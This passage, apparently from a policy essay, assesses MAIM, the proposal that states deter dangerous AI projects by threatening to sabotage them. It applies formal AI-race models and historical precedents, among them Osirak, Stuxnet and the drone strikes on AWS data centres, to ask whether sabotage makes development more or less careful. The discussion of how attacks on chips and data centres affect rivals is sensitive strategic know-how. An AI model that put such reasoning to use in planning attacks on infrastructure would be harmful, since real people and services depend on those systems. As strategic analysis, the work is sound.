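or at complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader has only a 30% chance of avoiding a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the chance would be 60%. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might arrive at such a result. Each cuts its precautions slightly in response to the other, until neither could do better by changing its own choice alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

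Armstrong and colleagues do not consider sabotage, so its effect is inferred from their formula. The table uses made-up capabilities and sets enmity to 1. It assumes that an attack lowers a team's capability and that both teams know the result before they choose their safety levels.

| What sabotage does | Capability of A | Capability of B | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 | A by 0.3 | 70% |
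| Sets A back by 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A by 0.1 | 90% |
| Sets A back by 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B by 0.2 | 80% |
| Sets B back by 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A by 0.5 | 50% |
| Sets both back by 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A by 0.3 | 70% |
| Halves both capabilities | 0.45 | 0.3 | A by 0.15 | 85% |

Sabotaging the leader narrows the lead and makes the winner less careful, while sabotaging the follower does the reverse. This is a problem for MAIM, because the leading project would normally be the first to reach MAIM's main red line. A six-month setback to an American project that was six months ahead would produce a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in this model. Mutual sabotage by itself leaves the risk unchanged if both sides lose the same amount, and raises it if both lose the same proportion.

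An attack could also increase enmity. Suppose that A leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the risk is 40%. If an attack on B widened the lead to 0.5 but raised enmity to 1, the risk would rise to 50%, because the added enmity would outweigh the benefit of the larger lead.

Sabotage looks better if it removes a competitor altogether. When teams know each other's capabilities and both µ and *e* are 1, the average risk is 75% with three teams and 67% with two.

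These results assume that the highest score always wins, that precautions always slow development, and that somebody always builds the AI. The last assumption rules out the main benefit that supporters of sabotage threats hope for, which is that nobody finishes for years.

### A follower that can still win

A larger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and may deploy it before they fully understand it. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. At level 3, it can deploy the technology without risk. At level 2, it can deploy either its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. At level 1, it has only one version, which it barely understands. Either state can also wait and hope to learn more. Both states lose 1 in a disaster, and a state loses *e*, which is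 less than 1, if its rival wins.

In one numerical example, a level-1 state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its technology, while a level-2 state can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance. A follower stuck at level 1 may take the 11% risk because it sees little other hope of winning. If it caught up, it would choose the 1% option, so the total risk would fall as the gap closed.

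Which way the result goes depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that one attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, through either victory or disaster. For suitable rates of learning and levels of risk, Stafford and colleagues prove that there are three cases:

- If the product is high, a follower gambles while it is behind, so a gap is more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is moderate, a follower waits until it has caught up before deploying anything, so a tie is more dangerous.
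- If it is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

A reckless follower can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy early to win before the follower causes a disaster.

This weakens the case for sabotaging followers. Suppose two hostile states are both at level 2, and saboteurs knock one back to level 1. With the numbers above, the victim might take an 11% risk instead of a 1% risk. A much heavier attack could leave it with so little chance of winning that it gives up. Moderate sabotage could therefore be worse than no sabotage or crippling sabotage.

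The model supports sabotaging the leader less than it may seem to. In the model, the gap closes because the follower learns more, which lets it use the technology more safely. Pulling the leader down to level 1 also closes the gap, but leaves both states with technology they barely understand. Stealing the leader's work is closer to what happens in the model, if the thief also learns how to use it safely. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness about the technology could also make a previously hopeless follower dangerous.

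They briefly discuss whether other countries should help one great power or hinder its rival. If a follower is about to gamble, the world might be safer if outsiders helped it catch up, or helped the leader pull so far ahead that the follower stopped competing. But they think it may be better to reduce enmity or to dissuade both sides from deploying the technology. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, which makes a change in enmity unusually easy to interpret.

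In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a technology slightly safer can also raise total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, a follower can hold back. Above 20%, an even safer outcome is possible, in which neither state deploys anything while one is behind. Tampering might make a state hold back in the same way, but only if the state suspected it and therefore thought its own system more dangerous.

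In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that knows the other teams' capabilities is sure to lose, so it has nothing to gain by trying harder. The frustrated follower in Stafford and colleagues' model gambles because its technology might still win. A country that was six months behind in AI but could start its own recursive self-improvement would look more like the second follower.

### Making AI development more expensive

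Sabotage may also make progress more expensive, for instance by destroying chips. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine what happens when the price of computing power changes. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

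The central quantity in the model, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If all developers are identical, making computing more expensive for everyone raises safety when θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how much safety improves with more computing and β measures how much performance improves with it.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster halves its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, that chance rises to 85%, because the weaker system is easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 77%, because the lost safety research outweighs that benefit. This suggests that sabotage that destroys computing power on both sides could make developers safer or less safe, even if it slowed them equally.

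Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer an outsider should help. In one set of examples, the stronger developer gets twice as much performance from the same computing, and the outsider can halve the price of computing for either developer. If the trade-off is steep, helping the weaker developer lowers safety more than helping the stronger one, because it narrows the lead and encourages both to cut corners. The safest choice is to help neither. If the trade-off is slight and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because the stronger developer's growing lead would otherwise push the weaker one to cut corners.

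By inference, sabotaging the leader when the trade-off is steep reduces safety by narrowing the lead, but may increase it by removing computing power. Sabotaging the follower may increase safety both by widening the lead and by removing computing power. Jensen and colleagues modelled cheaper computing for one side rather than an attack on the other, and did not test whether the two effects combine in this way.

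The size of the intervention matters too. A small subsidy to one developer may reduce safety, but with a huge one, that developer can be almost completely safe because its competitor can no longer keep up. An attack that all but eliminated one side might similarly let the other be safer. But MAIM's escalation ladder begins with small attacks, which might make the race more dangerous without settling it. The benefit of a decisive lead also depends on the winner being patient. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might not use its lead to improve safety.

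In this model, a government often can't justify sabotage by saying that its own project is slightly more careful than its rival's. When two developers differ only slightly in how hard they think safety is to achieve, helping the more cautious one often lowers safety. When the difference is large, helping the more cautious one is better, but only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. If developers instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is frequently better to help the less cautious one, because it is more likely to cut corners under pressure.

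Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving many numerical examples and did not prove that they hold in general. The developers in their model also cannot leave the race, so the model cannot show whether sabotage would persuade a country to give up.

The size of the lead may also affect the chance of an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has an incentive to offer this pact if the two are not too close in capability. Sabotage that narrows the lead could therefore remove the leader's reason to offer it.

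### What rivals know about each other

Sabotage threats work only if rivals can see each other's progress, but some race models suggest that this knowledge can itself be dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know no team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams. A higher µ means differences in capability can outweigh the advantage a team gains by skipping precautions.

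| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are most careful when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. They cannot tell whether they are close to winning, so cutting corners often adds risk without changing the result. A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong, so a dangerous winner appears only when both teams are weak. If both teams know both capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. The exception is the last row, where enmity and µ are both low and full knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

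Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that this danger is less general than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck with the formula

*chance that state 1 wins* = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level. The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 in *k* gives a 65% chance of winning. If *m* is 20, the same lead gives 88%. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

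More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves the chance of winning by more. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop most of their precautions. In very decisive races with high enmity, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, so full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Full knowledge is safer when races are less decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes when decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6.

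The spying needed to support a sabotage threat could make states more careful if luck plays a large part in AI research, but it could make a close race much more dangerous if a small lead almost guarantees victory. These models deal with whether a state knows how close its rival is, whereas critics of MAIM worry about a different kind of secrecy, in which hidden projects escape outside review. Inspectors could, in principle, check a project's safety without revealing how far it had got.

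Sabotage might also make a small lead worth less, because saboteurs would sometimes ruin the stronger project. The model implies that both sides would then usually be more careful. This is a possible argument for mutual threats that MAIM's supporters have not emphasized. However, luck in the model does not depend on how long a project takes, whereas a state could reduce its exposure to real saboteurs by hurrying.

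Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four, the United States had built 40. Better information could have reduced the urgency. But the Soviet launch of the first satellite in 1957 made the United States speed up by publicly revealing Soviet progress. These cases are better evidence about haste than about safety because they don't show whether either country took fewer precautions.

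The losing project's tests can also be dangerous. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. When states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is 1, their safety level halves if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. So sabotage that turns a likely winner into a likely loser may leave much of the danger in place, unless it also stops the project's tests.

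### Whether a shared disaster stops the race

In the models so far, states have already decided to compete. Other models address whether the prospect of a sufficiently bad disaster would deter them. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* (now titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) that it might not. In Tan's model, the first state to launch AGI pays a cost and receives the prize if the system is aligned. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer the same loss.

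Suppose the prize is worth 100, launching costs 10, a disaster costs each state 500, and the system has an 80% chance of being aligned. A state that launches can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. If it lets its rival launch, it can expect −100, because it still faces the 20% chance of disaster but has no chance of the prize. Launching is better by 70, even though the state loses on average. If a disaster cost 5,000, launching would still be better by 70, because the extra loss would be the same either way. Tan calls the conditions under which states launch despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

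This result depends on the rival launching an equally dangerous system if the state holds back. If holding back led the rival to wait, or gave it time to make its system safer, the prospect of a worse disaster would be a reason to hold back.

Sabotage would give a state another way to avoid the loss. Suppose, as an extension of Tan's example, that each state has a 50% chance of stopping the other's launch, and that a stopped launch brings neither state any gain or loss beyond the cost already paid. Launching is then worth −20 on average, while relying on sabotage alone is worth −50. The state would still prefer to launch unless its chance of stopping the rival were above 87.5%.

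A penalty that fell only on the launching state would work differently from a shared loss. In the original example, a penalty worth more than 70 would make launching worse than letting the rival go first. Tan proposes financial liability for disasters, but punishment by a rival could have a similar effect. The rival would have to act before the launch or in a way the winner could not prevent, since Tan assumes that a successful AGI would give its owner complete dominance.

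States may also race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. If a state thinks its own system would have an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 60%, that difference adds 100 to the value of launching first in this example. The difference adds more when a disaster would be worse.

Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the follower is far from finishing, because the leader can safely take its time. But a side that learns its rival is about to launch may deploy an unfinished system in self-defence. This resembles the behaviour of the frustrated follower in Stafford and colleagues' model, and it could happen just when MAIM relies most on monitoring.

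Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result by allowing joint restraint to prevent the disaster. In their RAND model, two countries each choose a careful "baseline" pace or an accelerated one. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful country has a chance *x*, below 50%, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*. Restraint by both is stable if

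*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

The right-hand side is a country's average gain from accelerating against a careful rival. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, this gain is 16. If the shared loss is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is above 16, neither has a reason to abandon joint restraint, but both may still accelerate if each expects the other to.

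Abraham and colleagues do not include sabotage, but their condition suggests where it could help. Indiscriminate sabotage would not change *x*, but if saboteurs attacked only accelerated projects, a careful country would be more likely to finish first. Raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower the cost needed for restraint from 16 to 8. Raising it above 0.5 would make the careful pace better whatever the rival did, so mutual acceleration would no longer be stable. Abraham and colleagues consider such a high value unrealistic for AGI, but sabotage aimed accurately at reckless projects might produce it.

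In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly and AGI may arrive in any round. Let *p* be the chance that a round ends without AGI, *C* what each country earns in such a round if both are careful, and *F* what a country earns if it alone accelerates. For countries that settle on one pace from the start, restraint is stable if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

With the numbers above and *c* = 10, the payoff per round must be at least 6 higher for restraint than for accelerating if *p* is 50%, but only about 0.7 higher if *p* is 90%. Threats that make an early arrival less likely could therefore help restraint last. In this example, they would not help if accelerating also had the higher payoff in the meantime, as it might for a country selling the latest AI services.

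Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the United States and China choosing among policies that include sabotage. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best policy whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of AGI "wonder weapons", the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and repeated play all make the situation less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' version, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint.

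Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and AGI spreading to more countries. As a made-up example, suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does. But if any sabotage also lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 because it raises the risks they share, sabotaging a cooperative rival yields only 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the rival sabotages, sabotage is still the better choice, because it yields −1 rather than −2.

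Shared risk leads to cooperation in Root's model but not in Tan's because countries in Root's model can reduce the risk by cooperating, while a state in Tan's model cannot reduce it by waiting. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is rational for both countries. Any such argument depends on whether each country thinks its own restraint would change the other's behavior.

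Root's result supports MAIM's descriptive claim that states will turn to sabotage without anyone recommending it. But it challenges the hope of MAIM's supporters that sabotage will lead to cooperation, because in Root's model sabotage replaces cooperation.

### Sabotage and safety in one model

No published race model appears to let states both sabotage each other and freely choose how much to spend on safety. Root models sabotage as a choice, while Armstrong and colleagues, and Trager and various co-authors, model safety as one.

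Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model from arms-race research, by Bas and Coe (2016), in which a strong state receives uncertain information about a weaker state's weapons programme and may go to war to stop it. How soon the strong state expects the programme to finish predicts war better than whether the programme exists. As Stafford and colleagues note, the strong state is not racing to develop the technology itself, so the model does not cover two AI projects that threaten each other.

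A combined model would have to specify how saboteurs choose their targets, because this could determine whether the threat encourages or discourages testing. Suppose that a project takes six months with full testing and three without, and that saboteurs have a 10% chance of stopping it each month. It has a 53% chance of finishing if it tests fully and a 73% chance if it does not, so the threat gives it a reason to skip testing. If the saboteurs attack only projects that skip testing, a project that tests fully is certain to finish and one that does not still has a 73% chance, so the threat gives projects a reason to test.

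## Whether targeted states slow down or speed up

Race models assume that governments weigh gains and losses in a particular way when a rival threatens them. The best evidence on how governments actually behave comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Exercises in which people play the leaders of rival states and companies add a little more. There is far more evidence about how long an attack delayed a project and how hard its owners worked on it afterwards than about whether their engineers took less care.

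### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel had already tried covert methods, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging the reactor cores meant for Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iraq continued its nuclear program, and Israel moved to an open attack, much as a state would climb MAIM's escalation ladder.

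A saboteur can face a deadline too. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued against waiting because bombing the reactor after it had started up could cause a nuclear meltdown.

The programme that Reiter describes after the strike was much larger and more secret than the one before it:

| | Before the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
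| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Main route to a bomb | Plutonium from the reactor | Enriched uranium |
| Outside observers | French technicians on site and regular visits from international inspectors | None at the secret sites |

Saddam Hussein brought Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from prison to work on the programme. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and had to build it in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was gone while the real work went on elsewhere. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their factories, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building easy to repair.

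MAIM's critics fear this reaction, but the strike may not fully explain it. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) attributes the end of Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms to both the strike and the war. It also quotes a US State Department intelligence assessment, written ten weeks after the attack, that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually acquiring a weapon.

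Scholars disagree about what Iraq was doing before the strike. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, but the source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability several people have disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who had access to newer Iraqi sources, concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not previously existed. She described the earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized", according to a USC Dornsife article.

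If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel's attack both sped up Iraq's unfocused nuclear effort and gave it a purpose. A government that had left AI to private companies might similarly decide after an attack that it needed its own programme.

Saddam's words to Jafar also suggest that an attack can make the finished project more valuable to its owner. In the earlier deterrence example, saboteurs who would also inflict 50 units of other damage needed more than a 60% chance of success to deter a project that cost 10 units and was worth 100. If the first attack convinces the state that a finished project would prevent further attacks and would therefore be worth 150, the saboteurs would need more than a 70% chance.

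### How much time the strike bought

The delay from an attack is the time between when the state would have finished without it and when it could finish afterwards. For Osirak, people disagree mainly about when Iraq would have finished without the attack. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks there was no substantial delay, because the reactor was unlikely to have produced a bomb.

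Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make varied widely. Reiter notes that even the most compact bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Dividing that amount by each annual estimate gives the time needed for one bomb's worth:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
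| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing. Making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians working on site. It would have used extra fuel, which France supplied, and Reiter thinks France would have cut off the supply once it realised what was happening.

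After the strike, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, which faced neither obstacle. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. Centrifuges spin uranium very fast to separate out the useful form. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright thought Iraq could have had enough for two by 1995. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

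Jeremy Tamsett defends the strike on the grounds that it forced Iraq to switch to enrichment, which presented supply and engineering problems that Iraq had not solved by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had also not worked out how to build the rest of the weapon, so it would have had no bomb in 1991 either way.

Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion lies between the two. The attack made Iraq more determined but pushed it onto a harder, slower route, and the programme that followed was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. A state can therefore work much harder after an attack and still take longer than the same effort would have taken before. The same might happen to an AI developer that had to scatter its chips among hidden sites.

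### Iran after Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm is a closer parallel to covert sabotage of an AI project because it damaged a programme already running at Iran's Natanz plant. In December 2010, Albright's research institute estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack, which is close to the 11% that Abecassis cites in his essay for MIRI.

Estimates of the delay are less certain. In 2012 David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, while other experts were more sceptical. In a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence for the worm's effect was circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the attack might even have benefited Iran overall.

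The lost machines alone could not account for a delay of 18 months. With 11% fewer centrifuges, a plant would need about 27 months to do 24 months' work. The higher estimates must therefore include other effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for the fault or an expansion Iran postponed. These effects are much harder to measure, and Iran's early centrifuges often broke down even without sabotage.

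*Strikes on Iran are not the victory many think* (2025), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, argues that Iran worked harder on its nuclear programme and fortified its facilities once Stuxnet became public. It also argues that military action and threats of it have mostly accelerated the programme, citing examples that include Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

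The timing does not always support this. Iran had begun to fortify its programme before the Stuxnet worm became public in 2010, since Western leaders revealed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009. It may have been reacting to the threat of an air strike instead. Iran also began exceeding the limits of its nuclear agreement in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement but before Soleimani's death. The order of events is consistent with threats speeding up the programme, but other causes were at work.

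### Syria after 2007 and Iran after 2025

Syria is the most encouraging case for supporters of sabotage. In September 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar, and Syria did not rebuild it. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, says the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, counts Syria and Iraq as countries that never managed to restart their programmes.

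Both could be right, since a government may keep an ambition it has no means of pursuing. But both make the point in passing and give no figures for spending or staff. Syria's civil war, which began less than four years after the strike, would probably have disrupted a nuclear programme anyway.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel struck nuclear sites, missile bases and scientists, and American bombers then attacked the most heavily protected facilities. *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, concludes that the strikes did significant damage but fell far short of destroying the nuclear programme.

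Analysts disagreed about what Iran would do next. The BESA Center thought it unlikely that Iran could restart successfully. On the day the attacks began, Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) predicted that many people in Tehran would call for a redoubled effort to build a bomb.

Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, quoted by Iran International, saw reasons why the attacks could either speed up or slow down Iran's pursuit of a bomb. They could strengthen Iranians who wanted one. But they could also make it more attractive to keep the ability to build a bomb without actually building one, because Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme and any rebuilding might bring another attack. Eisenstadt thought Iran might take its time for as long as it believed it faced these risks.

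That is roughly how MAIM is supposed to work, but it depends on the target expecting its rivals to notice a new attempt. If rivals attacked once and then had poor intelligence about the target, it would have much less reason to wait.

The strikes weakened inspections, which are one way to notice a new attempt. Grajewski (2025), in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, thought the physical damage to Fordow and Natanz mattered less in the long run than other effects. In July 2025 Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had monitored its nuclear sites. Supporters of MAIM hope that sabotage threats will persuade states to accept inspections, but the attacks on Iran had the opposite effect, at least at first.

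Iran's experience also raises doubts about whether stopping just short of a red line keeps a country safe. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines the period from 2023 to mid-2025, when Iran could have built a bomb fairly quickly but had not done so. In theory, this position protects a country because its enemies fear that an attack would make it finish the weapon. But it can also invite a preventive attack, and it did not stop the one in June 2025. Under MAIM, states would similarly have to trust that stopping short of an intelligence recursion will keep them safe.

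It is too late to learn much more about the effect of the June 2025 strikes alone, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. In September, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that the war showed no sign of letting up. Anything Iran now does with its nuclear programme is a response to this war as well as to the earlier strikes.

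### When attacks discourage and when they provoke

The difference between Syria and Iraq fits a hypothesis that Braut-Hegghammer puts forward in a 2011 policy brief, Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She thinks the response depends on how advanced the programme is:

| State of the programme | Likely response to an attack |
|---|---|
| Early research | The state may give up, because rebuilding looks too expensive and foreign suppliers may refuse to help |
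| Partly complete | The result is mixed, since rebuilding costs more but the state has a new reason to want a deterrent |
| Nearly complete | The state can rebuild quickly, has more invested in the project and may speed up |

On this view, the leading AI countries are at the dangerous end of the scale. The United States already has the staff, companies and methods to rebuild a project, and powerful people have a stake in rebuilding it. China has many of the same advantages but may find it harder to replace its best chips. A country only beginning to build large AI systems with imported equipment would be easier to discourage. MAIM would therefore work best against the least dangerous projects. Braut-Hegghammer did not write about AI, and offers the scale only as a plausible hypothesis.

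There are too few cases to test properly whether targeted states slow down or speed up. Braut-Hegghammer counts three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure before 2011: Osirak, al-Kibar and the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. Other attacks on nuclear sites took place during wars, when the target had many other reasons to change its plans.

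The attacked states are also not a random sample. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which governments bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities. In a related statistical study covering 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking a state's nuclear programme if they had fought that state before, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign-policy interests differed from theirs. The study does not cover whether attacks work.

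Governments tend to attack hostile, determined states, which might have worked harder on their programmes even without an attack, so sabotage may look more provocative in the historical record than it is. But governments probably also prefer targets they can destroy, which would make sabotage look more effective than it is.

Braut-Hegghammer advises combining force with something the target wants. Iran, Iraq and Libya all at some point offered to trade away their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States. She thinks a strike can make such a deal harder to reach, and that a state that has just been struck will probably continue its program unless it receives an incentive to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for an eventual agreement to share the benefits of AI, which might provide that incentive.

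### What the nuclear record leaves out

None of these accounts examines whether engineers in Iraq, Syria or Iran took fewer precautions after an attack. They record a loss of outside scrutiny, which could allow faults to go unnoticed. But the French technicians and international inspectors in Iraq were valuable mainly because they could catch someone diverting plutonium, so their absence is evidence of secrecy rather than carelessness. The nuclear record therefore suggests that attacks can make a state work harder and hide more, but it doesn't show whether they make a project less safe.

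Even good evidence of careless nuclear engineering would be hard to apply to AI. A badly made bomb will probably fail, and an accident at a secret reactor mostly endangers people nearby, but a misaligned superintelligence might work very well and endanger everyone, including the government that built it. Even under threat of attack, a government that understood this would have more reason to be careful than Saddam had.

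The countries in these cases were also in a different position from the AI powers. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons when it attacked Osirak, so Iraq could not have beaten it to the bomb. If China and the United States sabotaged each other's AI projects, each would worry that the other might attack again or finish first, so each might hurry more. Fear of nuclear war could have the opposite effect. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons, so the attackers could strike openly without risking nuclear retaliation. American and Chinese saboteurs would have to be more cautious, and their threats would probably be weaker.

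The pace would be different too. Iraq had about ten years between the Osirak strike and the Gulf War to recruit scientists, choose a new method and build secret sites. A state that expected superintelligence within a year or two could not do all of this in time. It would have to give up, negotiate or hurry with whatever equipment had survived. But a developer can copy a model's weights to another building, which Iraq could not do with a reactor.

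### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran is a more direct test of what happens when a state attacks data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud-computing company. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's equipment.

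Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the attack as part of a barrage against Gulf states, in retaliation for the strikes that killed Iran's leader. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of answering military force with economic pain. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, though the attack did have a link to military AI. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected it.

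The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary breakdown. In early March, Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). More than six months later, the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its UAE region's three groups of data centres. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline.

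This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that physical attacks on computing equipment can do lasting damage. A few drones put expensive facilities out of action for longer than the six-month lead that Wildeford and Delaney attributed to the United States in 2025. However, Amazon may have seen little point in finishing repairs while the war continued and Iran could attack again. A company racing to build superintelligence might have rebuilt faster or moved its work elsewhere.

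Amazon's customers did move elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the company told them to transfer their data to other regions and gave no date for finishing repairs. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The attack set back the UAE and Bahrain, but there is no sign that it slowed Amazon as a whole. Abecassis expects this pattern from attacks on AI projects.

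The strikes may have discouraged new projects in the Gulf. The UAE had planned an enormous data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as its first tenant. The Hindustan Times reported that by September OpenAI had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled. The newspaper describes the attacks as a new risk for American companies but does not show that they caused the delay.

Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE was also considering building data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement not to fortify data centres. If a few drone strikes are enough to make a government consider building underground, that agreement may be hard to keep once attacks begin.

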